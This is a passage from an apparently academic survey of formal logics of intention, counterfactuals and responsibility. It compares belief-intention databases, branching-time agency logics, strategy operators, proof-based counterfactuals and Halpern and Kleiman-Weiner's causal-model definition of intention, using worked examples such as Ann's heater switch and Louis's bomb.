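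Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published a formal version in 2010, and van Zee and Doder found several faults in it. One of these affects Dudley's case. Suppose he stores the beliefs that Nell will be dead at moment 2 and that she cannot be dead then if he unties her at moment 1. He then stores the intention to untie her. The databases pass the 2010 coherence test, which only checks that untying her is possible. But if we add that he will carry out the intention, his beliefs imply both that Nell will be dead at moment 2 and that she won't.

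Whether "Nell will be dead" is true depends on what Dudley does, so Van Zee and Doder allow the belief database to contain only what they call strong beliefs, which concern what is possible or inevitable however the agent acts. (This use of "strong" is unrelated to the strong claim.) The agent's weak beliefs are everything that follows from its strong beliefs together with the assumption that it will carry out its intentions.

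Van Zee and colleagues use trees for this. A strong belief concerns a whole tree of possible futures, while storing an intention picks out the branches on which the agent carries it out. Suppose Dudley intends to run to Nell at moment 0 and untie her at moment 1. His strong beliefs include:

INEVITABLE(if run at 0 and untie at 1, then Nell is alive at 2)

INEVITABLE(if not untie at 1, then Nell is dead at 2)

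These, together with his two intentions, give him the weak belief that Nell will be alive. He does not strongly believe it, because on some branches he stays at home and she dies. The planner uses only strong beliefs, so it still finds a reason for the rescue. On this view, premise 2 is true of weak beliefs and premise 3 of strong ones, and the argument fails because it treats the two kinds of belief as the same.

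The trivial conditionals remain, but only among the weak beliefs. Dudley weakly believes that he will untie Nell, so he also weakly believes every material conditional that begins "if I do not untie her". The second formula above is not trivial, because its truth depends on the branches on which he does not untie her. The competing formula, "inevitably, if not untie at 1, then Nell is alive at 2", is false on those same branches.

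This conditional resembles Cohen and Levesque's ALWAYS, which was too strong as a reading of the outcome counterfactual because a visitor might happen to come in and press Ann's switch. That objection is weaker here because the branches of a tree differ only in what the agent does, and each act has exactly one result in a given state. The possibilities that a visitor comes and that no visitor comes belong to separate trees rather than to branches of the same tree. Each tree therefore determines what would happen if Dudley acted differently, without any need to rank worlds by similarity. The theory can also handle the case of Alex's friend, since Alex can strongly believe that she will bring beer and treat the trees in which she forgets as less plausible. The drawback is that the theory has no acts with uncertain results, such as tossing a coin.

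### What the database leaves out

The separation lets a planner recognise a needless intention, but the database does not remove it. Under van Zee and colleagues' rules, when a new belief comes in, the database keeps all its intentions if the agent can still carry them out together. When Alex learns that his friend is bringing beer, he can still go to the shop, so the intention to go stays. The planner could overwrite that intention by storing a different act for the same moment, but the theory does not specify when it should.

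The database can also commit an agent to acts that nobody chose. Bobby intends to buy food at moment 0 and cleaning equipment at moment 2, but has money for only one of them. If the only way to do both is to rob a bank at moment 1, the two intentions are coherent, and Bobby weakly believes that it will rob a bank. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will inevitably not rob a bank, or removing robbery from its list of possible acts. Either change prevents the robbery, but only by treating it as impossible, when the actual objection is that Bobby should not do it.

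These logics are better understood than Cohen and Levesque's. Van Zee and colleagues give axioms, prove them sound and complete, and show that a program can decide in finite time whether any formula is satisfiable. Using the logics may still take a lot of computation. To check whether two intended acts fit together, the agent may have to consider every way of filling the time between them, and ten possible acts and five empty moments give 100,000 combinations. In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, Leask counts Shoham's view among theories that are typically neither put into operation nor tractable. Shoham and two colleagues did, however, put the basic idea to practical use in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

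For the strong claim, the most important omission is the goal. Dudley's database contains the entry "untie at 1" but doesn't record what the act is for. His weak beliefs include that Nell will live and that he will miss his breakfast, and both follow from his intentions in the same way. If he were going only for a reward, the entries could be identical. Ann's entries could also be identical in the wish and request histories, since in both she stores the same press at the same moment and expects the same warmth. Van Zee and Doder acknowledge that their notion of intention is restrictive and lacks important features.

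A designer could label each entry with its reason, such as "untie at 1, so that Nell lives". But like the condition attached to a relative persistent goal, the label would change what the program does only if the reason lapsed. It doesn't lapse here, because Nell's safety matters to Dudley throughout the rescue.

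## Adding counterfactuals to logics of action and intention, 2001 to 2020

To state the strong claim about an occasion when the agent's reason did not lapse, a logic has to describe what the agent would have done if the reason had lapsed. The obvious way is to add a counterfactual operator to the language.

### The strong claim as a formula

Let p □→ q mean "if p had been true, q would have been true", understood in terms of closest worlds as in Stalnaker and Lewis. Let W mean that the room, which is cold now, will be warm later tonight. Just before Ann presses the switch, the claim that she presses it in order to warm the room becomes:

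GOAL(W) and HAPPENS(press)

and ( not HAPPENS(press) □→ not W )

and ( not GOAL(W) □→ not HAPPENS(press) )

and ( BEL(HAPPENS(press) □→ not W) □→ not HAPPENS(press) )

The last three lines are the outcome, goal and means counterfactuals, in that order. Of Ann's four histories, only the wish history makes the whole formula true. The formula does not include W itself, because someone can press a switch in order to warm a room and then find that the heater is broken.

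The means counterfactual contains a second counterfactual, which a material conditional can't replace. In the request history, Ann could come to believe the material conditional "if I press, the room stays cold" just by becoming certain that she won't press. The closest world where she believes it might be one where she has decided to stay in her chair. The means counterfactual would then be true of her, even though she would happily press a dead switch for her landlord.

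The formula still only approximates the strong claim. Davidson's climber satisfies it even though he doesn't let go of the rope on purpose, and Frankfurt's Jones fails to satisfy it while acting for his own reasons. Reasoning with the formula also involves six complications.

### Choosing the closest worlds

Suppose Ann wants warmth because she walked home in the rain. To evaluate the goal counterfactual, we have to remove her wish. We can leave the rain in place and let the wish vanish at the last moment. Ann is then wet, cold and indifferent, and does not put the heater on, so the counterfactual is true. Or we can remove the rain that produced the wish. But on dry evenings a neighbour visits and Ann puts the heater on for him, so the counterfactual is false.

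Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, a dissertation from Amsterdam, proposes a ranking for counterfactuals about choices. It uses a tree of moments in which each complete branch is called a history. Each agent may have a choice rule, which is its usual way of choosing and may come from a preference, a habit or a program. To decide which of two histories is closer to the actual one, we apply three criteria in order:

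1. The closer history shares more of its past with the actual one.
2. If they tie, the closer history is the one where fewer agents choose differently at the point where it leaves the actual one.
3. If they still tie, the closer history is the one with fewer breaches of the agents' choice rules.

The first criterion favours a late change, so it still rains. But histories in these models diverge only through agents' actions or chance, so to apply the ranking to Ann's wish, we would have to treat losing the wish as one of her actions.

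The ranking also leaves some questions open. In one of Canavotto's examples, David bets on heads or tails, and Maxine then picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. David bets heads, Maxine flips the coin with two tails, and he loses. The three criteria imply only that he might have won if he had bet tails, because Maxine would have picked again. If we hold her pick fixed, since it did not depend on the bet, he would have won. Canavotto formalises both answers, the second by adding a criterion that favours histories where agents without a rule choose as they actually did.

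The same question can arise about Ann. Suppose that after she forms her wish, the landlord tosses a coin to decide whether to ask her to test the switch, and as a result doesn't ask. If we remove her wish and let him toss again, she might have pressed the switch for him, but she would not have pressed it if we hold the toss fixed.

### Overdetermined results and motives

If we dropped the outcome counterfactual, the formula would also be true in the timer history, which is the right result if we are asking why Ann pressed. But the remaining formula would not imply that her press contributed to the warmth, so we would need another way to state that it did.

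Overdetermined motives cause more trouble, because they can make the goal and means counterfactuals false too. Dropping these as well would leave only the weak claim that the agent has the goal and does the act.

### Realism and the missing worlds

Once Ann is certain that she will press, the closest worlds where she sits still are not among those she believes possible or, by realism, among those she aims for. The logic therefore needs another relation to reach them. Canavotto's ranking can compare any histories in the tree, and she evaluates a counterfactual at moments with the same clock time. Canavotto warns against confusing these "alternative presents" with what an agent is uncertain about.

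Realism also interferes with the goal counterfactual. It makes GOAL(W) true whenever Ann is certain that the room will warm, so she must lack this certainty in any world where GOAL(W) is false. The formula therefore removes her certainty, although it is meant to remove her wish.

This can give the wrong answer in the request history. If Ann doubts the heater in the closest world without GOAL(W), she still presses, because the landlord wants the switch tested. The goal counterfactual is then false, as it should be. But if in the closest such world she is unsure whether she will get up, she may not press, and the goal counterfactual may be true. We wanted a case where Ann is as confident as ever but indifferent to the warmth, and Cohen and Levesque's models don't allow it. Rao and Georgeff's weaker link between goals and beliefs allows it. So to add the formula to the 1990 theory, we would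 also have to weaken realism or introduce a separate operator for desire.

### Inferences that fail

Suppose Ann shares the room with Tom, who also wants it warm but leaves the heater to her. Consider three statements:

- If Ann had not wanted warmth, she would not have pressed.
- If Ann had not pressed, the room would have stayed cold.
- If Ann had not wanted warmth, the room would have stayed cold.

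The first two counterfactuals are true. The second holds because in the closest worlds where Ann does not press the switch, she still wants warmth but is slow to act, and Tom waits for her. The third is false, because if she had not wanted warmth, she would have told Tom, and he would have pressed the switch himself. Counterfactuals are therefore not transitive, and a proof that moves from one goal to the next can fail at any step.

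Chaining does work if the second link also contains the condition of the first. Two principles that are valid in Canavotto's models show why:

If (p and q) □→ r, then p □→ (if q then r)

If p □→ (if q then r) and p □→ q, then p □→ r

Together they let us infer p □→ r from p □→ q and (p and q) □→ r. In the example, the second link would have to be "if Ann had neither wanted warmth nor pressed, the room would have stayed cold", which is false because of Tom. In a long plan, each link would have to repeat all the conditions before it.

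Contraposition fails too. On an evening when Ann neither wants warmth nor presses, "if she had not wanted warmth, she would not have pressed" is true, because the actual world is the closest one to itself and both parts are true there. The contrapositive, "if she had pressed, she would have wanted warmth", is false if she would have pressed only at the landlord's request.

Strengthening the antecedent can also turn a true counterfactual into a false one, as the visitor who might have pressed Ann's switch showed. It is safe under a condition that Canavotto includes among her valid principles:

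If p □→ r, and it is not the case that p □→ not q, then (p and q) □→ r

The visitor violates this condition, since no visitor would have come if Ann had not pressed.

### Facts and beliefs

In the timer history the outcome counterfactual is false, but Ann believes it. Conversely, if she believed there was a timer when there wasn't, the warmth would depend on her press, but she would believe it didn't. She would then have no reason to press for warmth.

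To explain why Ann acted, we should therefore put the outcome counterfactual inside her beliefs:

BEL( not HAPPENS(press) □→ not W )

With this change, the formula is true in the timer history as well as the wish history. We need the original version, which concerns the facts, to decide whether she deserves credit for the warm room.

The means counterfactual should be about what Ann would do, not what she believes she would do. In the habit history, she may sincerely believe that she would leave a dead switch alone, but she is wrong. The same is true of the goal counterfactual, because people can be mistaken about which motive they are acting on. An explanation of her act therefore needs one counterfactual that she believes and two that are true.

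### The price in axioms

Canavotto gives a sound and complete set of axioms for a logic of action without a counterfactual operator. For a version with choice rules, she proves that the axioms are sound and conjectures that they are complete. She then adds the operator and proves that various principles are valid, some of which depend on the ranking. One of these is that if q would have been settled had p been true, then it is settled that q would have been true had p been true. This is valid if we rewind and let everything after the change happen again, but can fail if we hold independent choices fixed. People who disagree about Maxine's coin may therefore also disagree about whether this principle is valid.

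Logicians also disagree about tense. Suppose Max replaces Maxine and always picks the coin that makes David lose. David bets heads and loses. Before the bet, "if David bets tails, he will lose" was true. Is it true afterwards that if he had bet tails, he would have lost? Richmond Thomason and Anil Gupta answered no in 1981. On Canavotto's reading, they hold as much as possible fixed up to the time of speaking, including the coin Max has already flipped. She answers yes, because she holds the past fixed only up to the time of the bet. Her answer makes it valid to infer "if p had been true then, q would have been true then" from "it was true that if p, then q", and vice versa.

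The amount of computation a logic requires depends on how it identifies the counterfactual situation. This may only involve replacing one strategy with another, or it may require searching through many sets of premises.

### Seeing to it that

The most prominent philosophical logic of agency, which Nuel Belnap and colleagues and John Horty set out in books of 2001, describes what agents see to. It uses a tree of histories, and an agent's choice narrows down which of them may become actual. In the version that Canavotto uses, where an act takes one step, an agent sees to it that p if:

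- p is true next on every history where the agent does what it is now doing, and
- p is not already settled, so there is some history through the present moment on which p is not true next.

Under the second condition, once the rain is inevitable, the farmer who ploughs because he expects the monsoon does not see to it that it rains. Likewise, Ann does not see to it that the room warms if her timer is already running and cannot fail.

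But this condition requires only that the result could have failed to occur, which is weaker than the outcome counterfactual. Suppose Tom also has a switch and presses it at the same moment as Ann. Her press guarantees that the room warms, and this was not already settled, since both of them could have left their switches alone. So Ann sees to it that the room warms. Yet if she had not pressed her switch, the room would still have warmed because of Tom.

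Canavotto uses a shooting to show that the first condition can be too strong. Alice shoots and kills Dan while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, stands petrified. There is a history where Alice shoots and Beth intervenes, so shooting does not guarantee Dan's death. Under this condition, Alice therefore does not see to it that Dan is dead, although he would have lived if she had not fired.

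Neither condition involves a ranking or a state of mind, so the logic avoids the complications about closeness and realism but cannot express the goal counterfactual or the means counterfactual. If the heater is reliable, Ann sees to it that the room warms in each of the wish, request and habit histories.

### But-for and NESS tests

To deal with cases like the shooting, Canavotto adds types of action and a relation of opposition between them. Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting. The expected results of an act are whatever follows on every history where the agent does it and nobody opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shooting, but not of Beth's standing still.

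She then formalises two tests for whether an act actually contributed to a result. The first is the but-for test:

An act is a but-for cause of p if p comes about and, given what everyone else does, p would not have come about if the agent had chosen any other act.

This but-for test expresses an outcome counterfactual without ranking worlds. It holds the other agents' acts fixed and considers every alternative open to this agent, so it is stricter than the closest-worlds version. If Ann also had a gas stove but would otherwise have sat in her chair, the closest-worlds version is true, yet the but-for test fails because she could have lit the stove instead.

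The second test comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, and NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set":

An act is a NESS cause of p if it belongs to a set of acts that the agents actually perform, the set guarantees p, and no smaller part of the set does.

Canavotto illustrates the difference with an example set in a shop. Alice is closing the door, Beth grabs her to stop her, and Carl gets in. Beth's and Carl's acts are but-for causes of Carl's being inside. Alice's act is not, because he would also have got in if she had left the door open. In a second version, Diana also pushes Carl, and she is strong enough to get him in whatever the others do. None of the acts then passes the but-for test. But Diana's, Beth's and Carl's acts are all NESS causes, because Diana's push guarantees the result by itself, and Beth's and Carl's acts guarantee it together, though neither does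 so alone.

The NESS test can handle two causes that both operate, but not a backup that does nothing. It correctly counts both Ann's and Tom's presses as causes of the warmth. When the backup is a timer that is already set and cannot fail, the warmth is settled, and under Canavotto's definitions nobody is responsible for something settled. We could instead treat the timer as an agent that might have been off. Ann's press then passes the test, since it guarantees warmth and warmth is not settled. But the timer also guarantees warmth by being ready, so it passes too, although it never started the heater.

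Canavotto calls an agent strongly responsible for a result if the agent's act passes the but-for test, and plainly responsible if it passes the NESS test. In both cases the result must also be expected from the act and not settled, and the agent must have had an alternative. In the shooting, Beth's standing still passes both tests because Dan would have lived if she had intervened. But his death is not an expected result of her standing still, so only Alice is responsible.

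The theory deliberately sets beliefs and intentions aside, so it expresses neither the goal counterfactual nor the means counterfactual. Canavotto describes a case where this omission causes a problem. If the bang of Alice's gun is enough to make Beth faint, the definitions make Alice responsible for the fainting, which seems wrong. Canavotto suggests that the fainting has no intrinsic connection with the goal of the shot, and that the logic should represent goals.

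### Replacing a strategy

A logic can also avoid the search for closest worlds by naming the alternative. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (2005), start from a logic of what groups of agents are able to enforce. They add a record of the acts that each agent intends in each state, and assume that agents do only what they intend. Their new operator can be written STR:

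STR(agent, s) p is true if p is true once we replace the agent's intentions with strategy s and leave everything else as it is.

With it, we can write the outcome counterfactual about Ann as:

STR(Ann, sit still) INEVITABLE(not W)

Here "inevitable" covers only the courses of events in which every agent acts as it intends. If the visitor intends to stay at home, this excludes the course in which he walks in and presses the switch. Cohen and Levesque's ALWAYS could not exclude it. We still have to choose which strategy represents "not pressing". If s allows Ann to do anything except press, and one of the permitted acts is lighting a stove, the formula is false.

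The operator changes only the record of intentions and leaves the tree of possible events intact. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, agents move cargo between London and Paris by rocket. Two of the agents can keep the rocket in London forever while always being able to fly it to Paris. This could not be true in a logic that deletes the acts an agent does not intend. A second use of the operator for the same agent cancels the first, which makes intentions easy to revise.

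Jamroga and colleagues define goals by the same means. Agents have the goal p if their strategy guarantees p whatever the others do, but p would not be inevitable if everyone could do anything. In the rocket example, the tank is empty, and the third agent, the only one that can refuel it, intends to stay idle. The rocket therefore never leaves London, and by this definition the idle agent has the goal that the rocket stay there forever. Jamroga and colleagues call the definition preliminary for reasons like this, since it does not separate goals from unwelcome consequences.

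Under the definition, Ann has the goal of a warm room in the request history, where she foresees the warmth as a side effect. She does not have that goal in the timer history, because the room would warm whatever she did, even though warmth is her only reason for getting up and she doesn't know about the timer. The models contain no beliefs, so the definition can depend only on the facts.

For a related reason, the operator cannot express the goal and means counterfactuals. It lets us ask what would happen if Ann had a different strategy, but not which strategy she would have had without her wish. Agents in these models also do only what they intend, so the models exclude cases where Ann presses a switch out of habit, whatever she intends.

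In return, the approach allows formulas to be checked quickly. The time to check a formula in a given model grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Each use of the operator requires revising the model once but does not require a ranking.

### Plans for cases that do not arise

Roy's earlier Amsterdam dissertation, *Thinking before Acting* (2008), comes closer to the means counterfactual. It discusses Bratman's example of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber wants to weaken the enemy by killing the children in a school. Strategic Bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory next to the school, and knows that the children will die. Both drop their bombs, with the same results. But if the children had been moved elsewhere, Terror Bomber would have changed his plan and Strategic Bomber would not have.

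Roy represents this by extending the pilots' decision tree with a chance event that determines whether the school is full or empty. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point, including those it never reaches. Terror Bomber's strategy is to bomb only if the children are there, and Strategic Bomber's is to bomb in either case. The payoff can then depend on both the outcome h and the strategy s that led to it:

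An intention has counterfactual consequences if the payoff of some outcome h is different when the agent reaches h with a different strategy s.

For example, suppose that destroying the factory is worth 10 to either pilot, and that a prosecution for war crimes, which only Terror Bomber would face, reduces the payoff by 8. If the school is full, bombing is worth 10 to Strategic Bomber and 2 to Terror Bomber. If the school is equally likely to be full or empty, Strategic Bomber's expected payoff is 10. Terror Bomber's is 1, the average of 2 for bombing when the school is full and 0 for staying at home when it is empty.

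We can do the same for Ann by adding a chance event that determines whether the switch works. Her strategy is to press only if it works in the wish and timer histories, and to press either way in the request and habit histories. This matches the means column of the original table. A further chance event, which determines whether the landlord has asked, separates the request from the habit. However, this assumes that a strategy describes what Ann would do. If it describes only what she *plans* to do, it may not reveal her habit, since she might plan to leave a dead switch alone and press it anyway.

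Roy assumes that agents always know where they are in the tree, so their beliefs about the present situation match the facts. He names two open problems. He knows of no theorem that specifies which patterns of choice would justify ascribing such payoffs to an agent, and there is no systematic way to find the right extension of a tree. The second is the problem of closest worlds again, because whoever adds the chance event decides which alternatives matter. Roy then sets these intentions aside and works with simpler decision problems.

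Canavotto's choice rules give a similar result without special payoffs. When David bets heads, Max flips the coin with two tails. If David had bet tails, that coin would have made David win, so Max would have flipped the other coin. This is the means counterfactual in a case where Max can see all the relevant facts. But the models only mark which acts would break a rule, and do not represent the rule or its purpose. The marks would be the same if Max did not care who won and had a habit of contradicting David. We also cannot use the models to ask what Max would have done without his goal.

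Mistakes raise a further difficulty. Suppose Max can also choose a fair coin, and flips it by mistake after David bets heads. Both of Canavotto's rankings imply that Max would have followed his rule if David had bet tails. She points out that this should depend on why he made the mistake. He might not have made it if he was only briefly inattentive, but he would have if the coins were wrongly labelled. He may also have given up the rule, in which case we can't tell which coin he would have flipped.

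### Counterfactuals as proofs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, reject possible worlds altogether. Their language has operators for belief, desire and intention, as well as quantifiers such as "every", so all three counterfactuals can be written in it. They define the counterfactual by what a program can prove:

We can prove "if p had been true, q would have been true" from a list of premises when p contradicts itself, or when some of the premises are consistent with p and, together with p, imply q.

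Suppose the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To assume that Socrates is not mortal, we have to give up one of them. If we keep the general law, we can prove that if Socrates had not been mortal, he would not have been human.

The rule does not refer to possible worlds, but choosing which premises to keep raises the same problem as choosing which worlds are closest. The rule allows *any* consistent selection of premises, so it proves too much. If we keep the premise that Socrates is human instead of the general law, we can also prove that if he had not been mortal, he would still have been human. Similarly, if the premises include the fact that Ann presses, we can keep it while supposing that she does not want warmth, and so prove that she would have pressed anyway, even if other premises prove that she would not have. A usable version would need a rule for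 which premises to give up first.

Adding information does not help either, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that new premises never invalidate an earlier conclusion. If a program has proved that the room would have stayed cold without Ann's press, it can still prove this after receiving information about the timer, unless someone removes an old premise.

The logic clearly distinguishes facts from beliefs. To prove that Ann believes a counterfactual, the program may select only from her beliefs. In the timer history, it can therefore prove that she believes the room would have stayed cold, and separately prove from the facts that the room would have warmed.

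In the worst case, the program has to try every selection of premises, and 15 premises allow 32,768 selections. There is no general method for checking whether a selection is consistent, so the program looks for a contradiction until a time limit runs out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested it on 16 problems with between 2 and 15 premises. The program took about 2.5 seconds on average to prove a counterfactual, and 11 seconds at most. Proving a material conditional with the same false "if" part took about 0.17 seconds.

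Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built the logic for the doctrine of double effect, a principle about acts with both good and bad effects. The doctrine requires, among other things, that the agent neither intend the bad effects nor use them as a means. One clause requires reluctance. They express part of this clause as a counterfactual the agent believes, that if it were in a situation that offered a permitted act with no bad effects, it would not do the harmful act. The program proved this in about 8.4 seconds.

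This changes the agent's options but not its goals or its beliefs about the harmful act, so it is not one of the three counterfactuals. It might still help show an agent's reasons, since someone who wanted the harm would choose the harmful act even if a harmless one were available. But the proof relies on the premise that agents who are not in a dilemma choose acts with only good effects. That premise rules out an agent who wants the harm, so the proof can't be used to detect one.

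## Intention defined in causal models, 2018 to 2023

Every way of adding counterfactuals to a logic of intention required someone to decide what stays the same when we suppose that Ann did not want warmth or did not press the switch. With a structural causal model, the model's builder decides this in advance by writing down what depends on what. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) traces these models to the equations that economists used in the 1940s and 1950s.

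### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables are background conditions, whose values come from outside the model. Each of the others has one equation, which gives its value in terms of other variables. In the models below, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so we can calculate the other values one by one from the background conditions.

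Take Ann's evenings again: on rainy ones she wants warmth, and on dry ones she puts the heater on for a visiting neighbour. Four variables are enough, each with the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- R, whether it rains (a background condition)
- G, whether Ann wants warmth, with the equation G = R
- N, whether the neighbour visits, with the equation N = 1 − R
- P, whether Ann presses the switch, which is 1 if G or N is 1, and otherwise 0

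Tonight it is raining, so G = 1, N = 0 and P = 1. To find out what Ann would have done if she had not wanted warmth, we delete the equation for G, write G = 0 in its place, and solve the equations again. R is still 1, so N is still 0, and P is now 0. The goal counterfactual is true. Replacing an equation in this way is called an intervention, and the general rule is:

"If X had been x, q would have been true" holds if q is true after we replace the equation for X with X = x and solve the equations again with the same background conditions.

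In this model Ann presses the switch every evening. If we *learn* that she doesn't want warmth, we should conclude that it is dry, that the neighbour has come and that she is pressing the switch for him. But if we instead *suppose* that she doesn't want warmth tonight, we should conclude that she stays in her chair. Pearl illustrates the difference with a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have.

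When we don't know the background conditions, Pearl's procedure has three steps. We use what we have observed to update our probabilities for the background conditions, replace the equation, and solve the resulting model. Someone who sees only that Ann wants warmth would first infer that it is raining, and would keep the rain in the later steps.

### What an intervention holds fixed

An intervention replaces one equation and keeps all the others, along with the background conditions. The rain does not depend on Ann's wish, so an intervention on the wish always leaves the rain unchanged, whereas the closest-worlds account left open whether it would change. The same rule gives a definite answer about what would have happened if David had bet tails. Maxine's random choice of coin is a background condition, so she would still have flipped the coin with two tails and he would have won. Max wants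 David to lose, so the equation for his choice includes the bet, and his choice changes with it.

The philosopher Kit Fine raised a difficulty for ranking worlds by similarity. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where someone had disconnected the button, so that nothing happened, looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl replies that an intervention only presses the button and doesn't change the equation that connects it to the missiles, so the war follows.

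All of this is compatible with Lewis's logic. Halpern proves in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) that a formula about interventions is valid in causal models without loops exactly when it is valid in a certain subclass of Lewis-style models. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), Galles and Pearl also rank worlds by closeness, counting one world as closer than another if fewer local interventions would turn it into the starting world.

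The causal model covers fewer counterfactuals, however. Pearl (2017) points out in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that the basic theory does not cover "if X had been this or that". Suppose Ann could press the switch, read a book or light a gas stove. "If she had not pressed" then means "if she had read a book or lit the stove", and we cannot intervene until we choose one of the two. The model's builder also has to get the equations right. But two people who disagree about Ann can argue about one equation at a time, and they may be able to test it by experiment.

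Intervening on one variable still gives the wrong answer when a cause has a backup. Let T be 1 if someone has set the timer, and let S be 1 if the timer starts the heater, which it does only when T = 1 and P = 0. The room is warm if P or S is 1. In the timer history, setting P to 0 makes S equal to 1, and the room warms anyway. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause lets us hold other variables at their actual values. The timer did not start the heater, so we may keep S at 0 while we set P to 0. The room then stays cold, so Ann's press counts as a cause of the warmth. The timer being set does not count, because the room warms without it as long as she presses. Under the NESS test, both were causes. The improvement depends on including S, because without it the press and the timer are parts of a joint cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

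### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in terms of an agent's probabilities and preferences. Their definition addresses whether Ann pressed in order to get the warmth, which is a separate question from whether she caused it. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of a causal model and its background conditions, and has a utility function that gives a number to every possible combination of values of the other variables.

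Let EU(a) be the expected utility of doing a, which is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Let EU(b, with O as under a) be the expected utility of doing b instead, if the variables in the set O nevertheless took the values that a would have given them. The definition compares a with a reference set of alternatives:

An agent intends to affect O by doing a if some set O′, which contains O, meets two conditions:

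1. For at least one alternative b in the reference set, EU(b, with O′ as under a) ≥ EU(a).
2. For every smaller set O\* within O′, and every b in the reference set, EU(b, with O\* as under a) < EU(a).

Under the first condition, if the agent could have the results in O′ without doing a, some alternative would be at least as good as a. The second condition, minimality, excludes from O′ anything not needed to meet the first. The empty set must therefore fail the first condition, which means a must be strictly better than the alternatives to begin with. Buridan's donkey, choosing between equally good bales, therefore intends nothing by taking the left bale *rather than the right*, but if the alternative is to starve, it intends to eat.

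An example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the calculation. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose his only alternative is not to burn the garage. The payout is worth 10 to him, the trouble of setting the fire subtracts 1, and he doesn't care about the car, so burning the garage is worth 9.

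| What we hold at the value burning would give it | Worth of not burning | Worth of burning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| The payout | 10 | 9 |
| The car's loss | 0 | 9 |
| The payout and the car's loss | 10 | 9 |

If Bob got the money anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends to affect the payout. If the car were lost anyway, he would still prefer to burn the garage. The last row meets the first condition but not the second, because the payout alone is enough. The car's loss therefore belongs to no minimal set, and Bob does not intend it, whether or not he regrets it. We can also add a variable for the fire and make the payout depend on it. If the garage caught fire without him, he would get the money without the trouble of burning it himself, so he intends the fire as a means.

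Cohen and Levesque's treatment of side effects depended on what the agent would later believe. The causal-model definition classifies the three dental patients the same way, because they have the same beliefs and preferences when they enter the waiting room.

### Louis's bomb

The definition allows O′ to be larger than O because an agent may have more than one sufficient motive. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and prison is worth −200. Suppose he believes he has a 10 percent risk of prison if he plants the bomb and none if he doesn't.

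Planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to Louis. Not planting it would be worth 100 if Rufus were going to die anyway, but 0 if only Sibella were, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies but not whether Sibella does.

Now suppose each death is worth 50 and planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would plant it to kill Rufus. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that he intends neither. But if both were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so the two deaths together form a minimal set and he intends to affect both.

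An agent can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens to it. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intending a particular outcome separately. The agent must intend to affect the relevant variable, think the act could produce the outcome, and expect at least as much utility from that outcome as from any other possible value of the variable. In the surgeon's case, the outcome that meets these conditions is the cure.

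Under the last requirement, the intended outcome must be the best one possible, so someone who buys a lottery ticket would intend to win the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is the better word when success is unlikely, and that an agent may hope for any of several good results.

### Compared with what?

The obvious reference set, everything else the agent could do, can give strange results. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. After this cost, the first programme is worth 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0, so he chooses the first.

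If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would give him 5 schools and 5 clinics, worth 9 after costs, and he would switch. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, he would stay with the first. So he apparently intends to support only the schools. If we instead compare his choice with doing nothing, only both guarantees together would change his mind, so he intends to support schools and clinics.

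In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the pay and to impress her. If the alternative is an equally well-paid job that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Both results seem right, because the first concerns why he works and the second concerns why he took this job rather than the other.

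Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the reference set to include what society regards as the moral choice. For example, a rescuer can save one man, or save two others and ruin his own shoes. If he saves the one, and we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save that man. If we add rescuing the two to the reference set, he also intends to spare his shoes, as someone accusing him might say. His beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, so two observers may ascribe different intentions to him because they expect different things of him.

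### What becomes of the three counterfactuals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise their idea informally as the counterfactual that the agent would not have done the act if it had made no difference to the outcome. An act can make no difference because the goal fails to come about even if the agent acts, or because it comes about whether or not the agent acts. Anscombe mentioned both cases when she described what would contradict a man's intention. The means counterfactual concerns the first case, and their definition uses the second.

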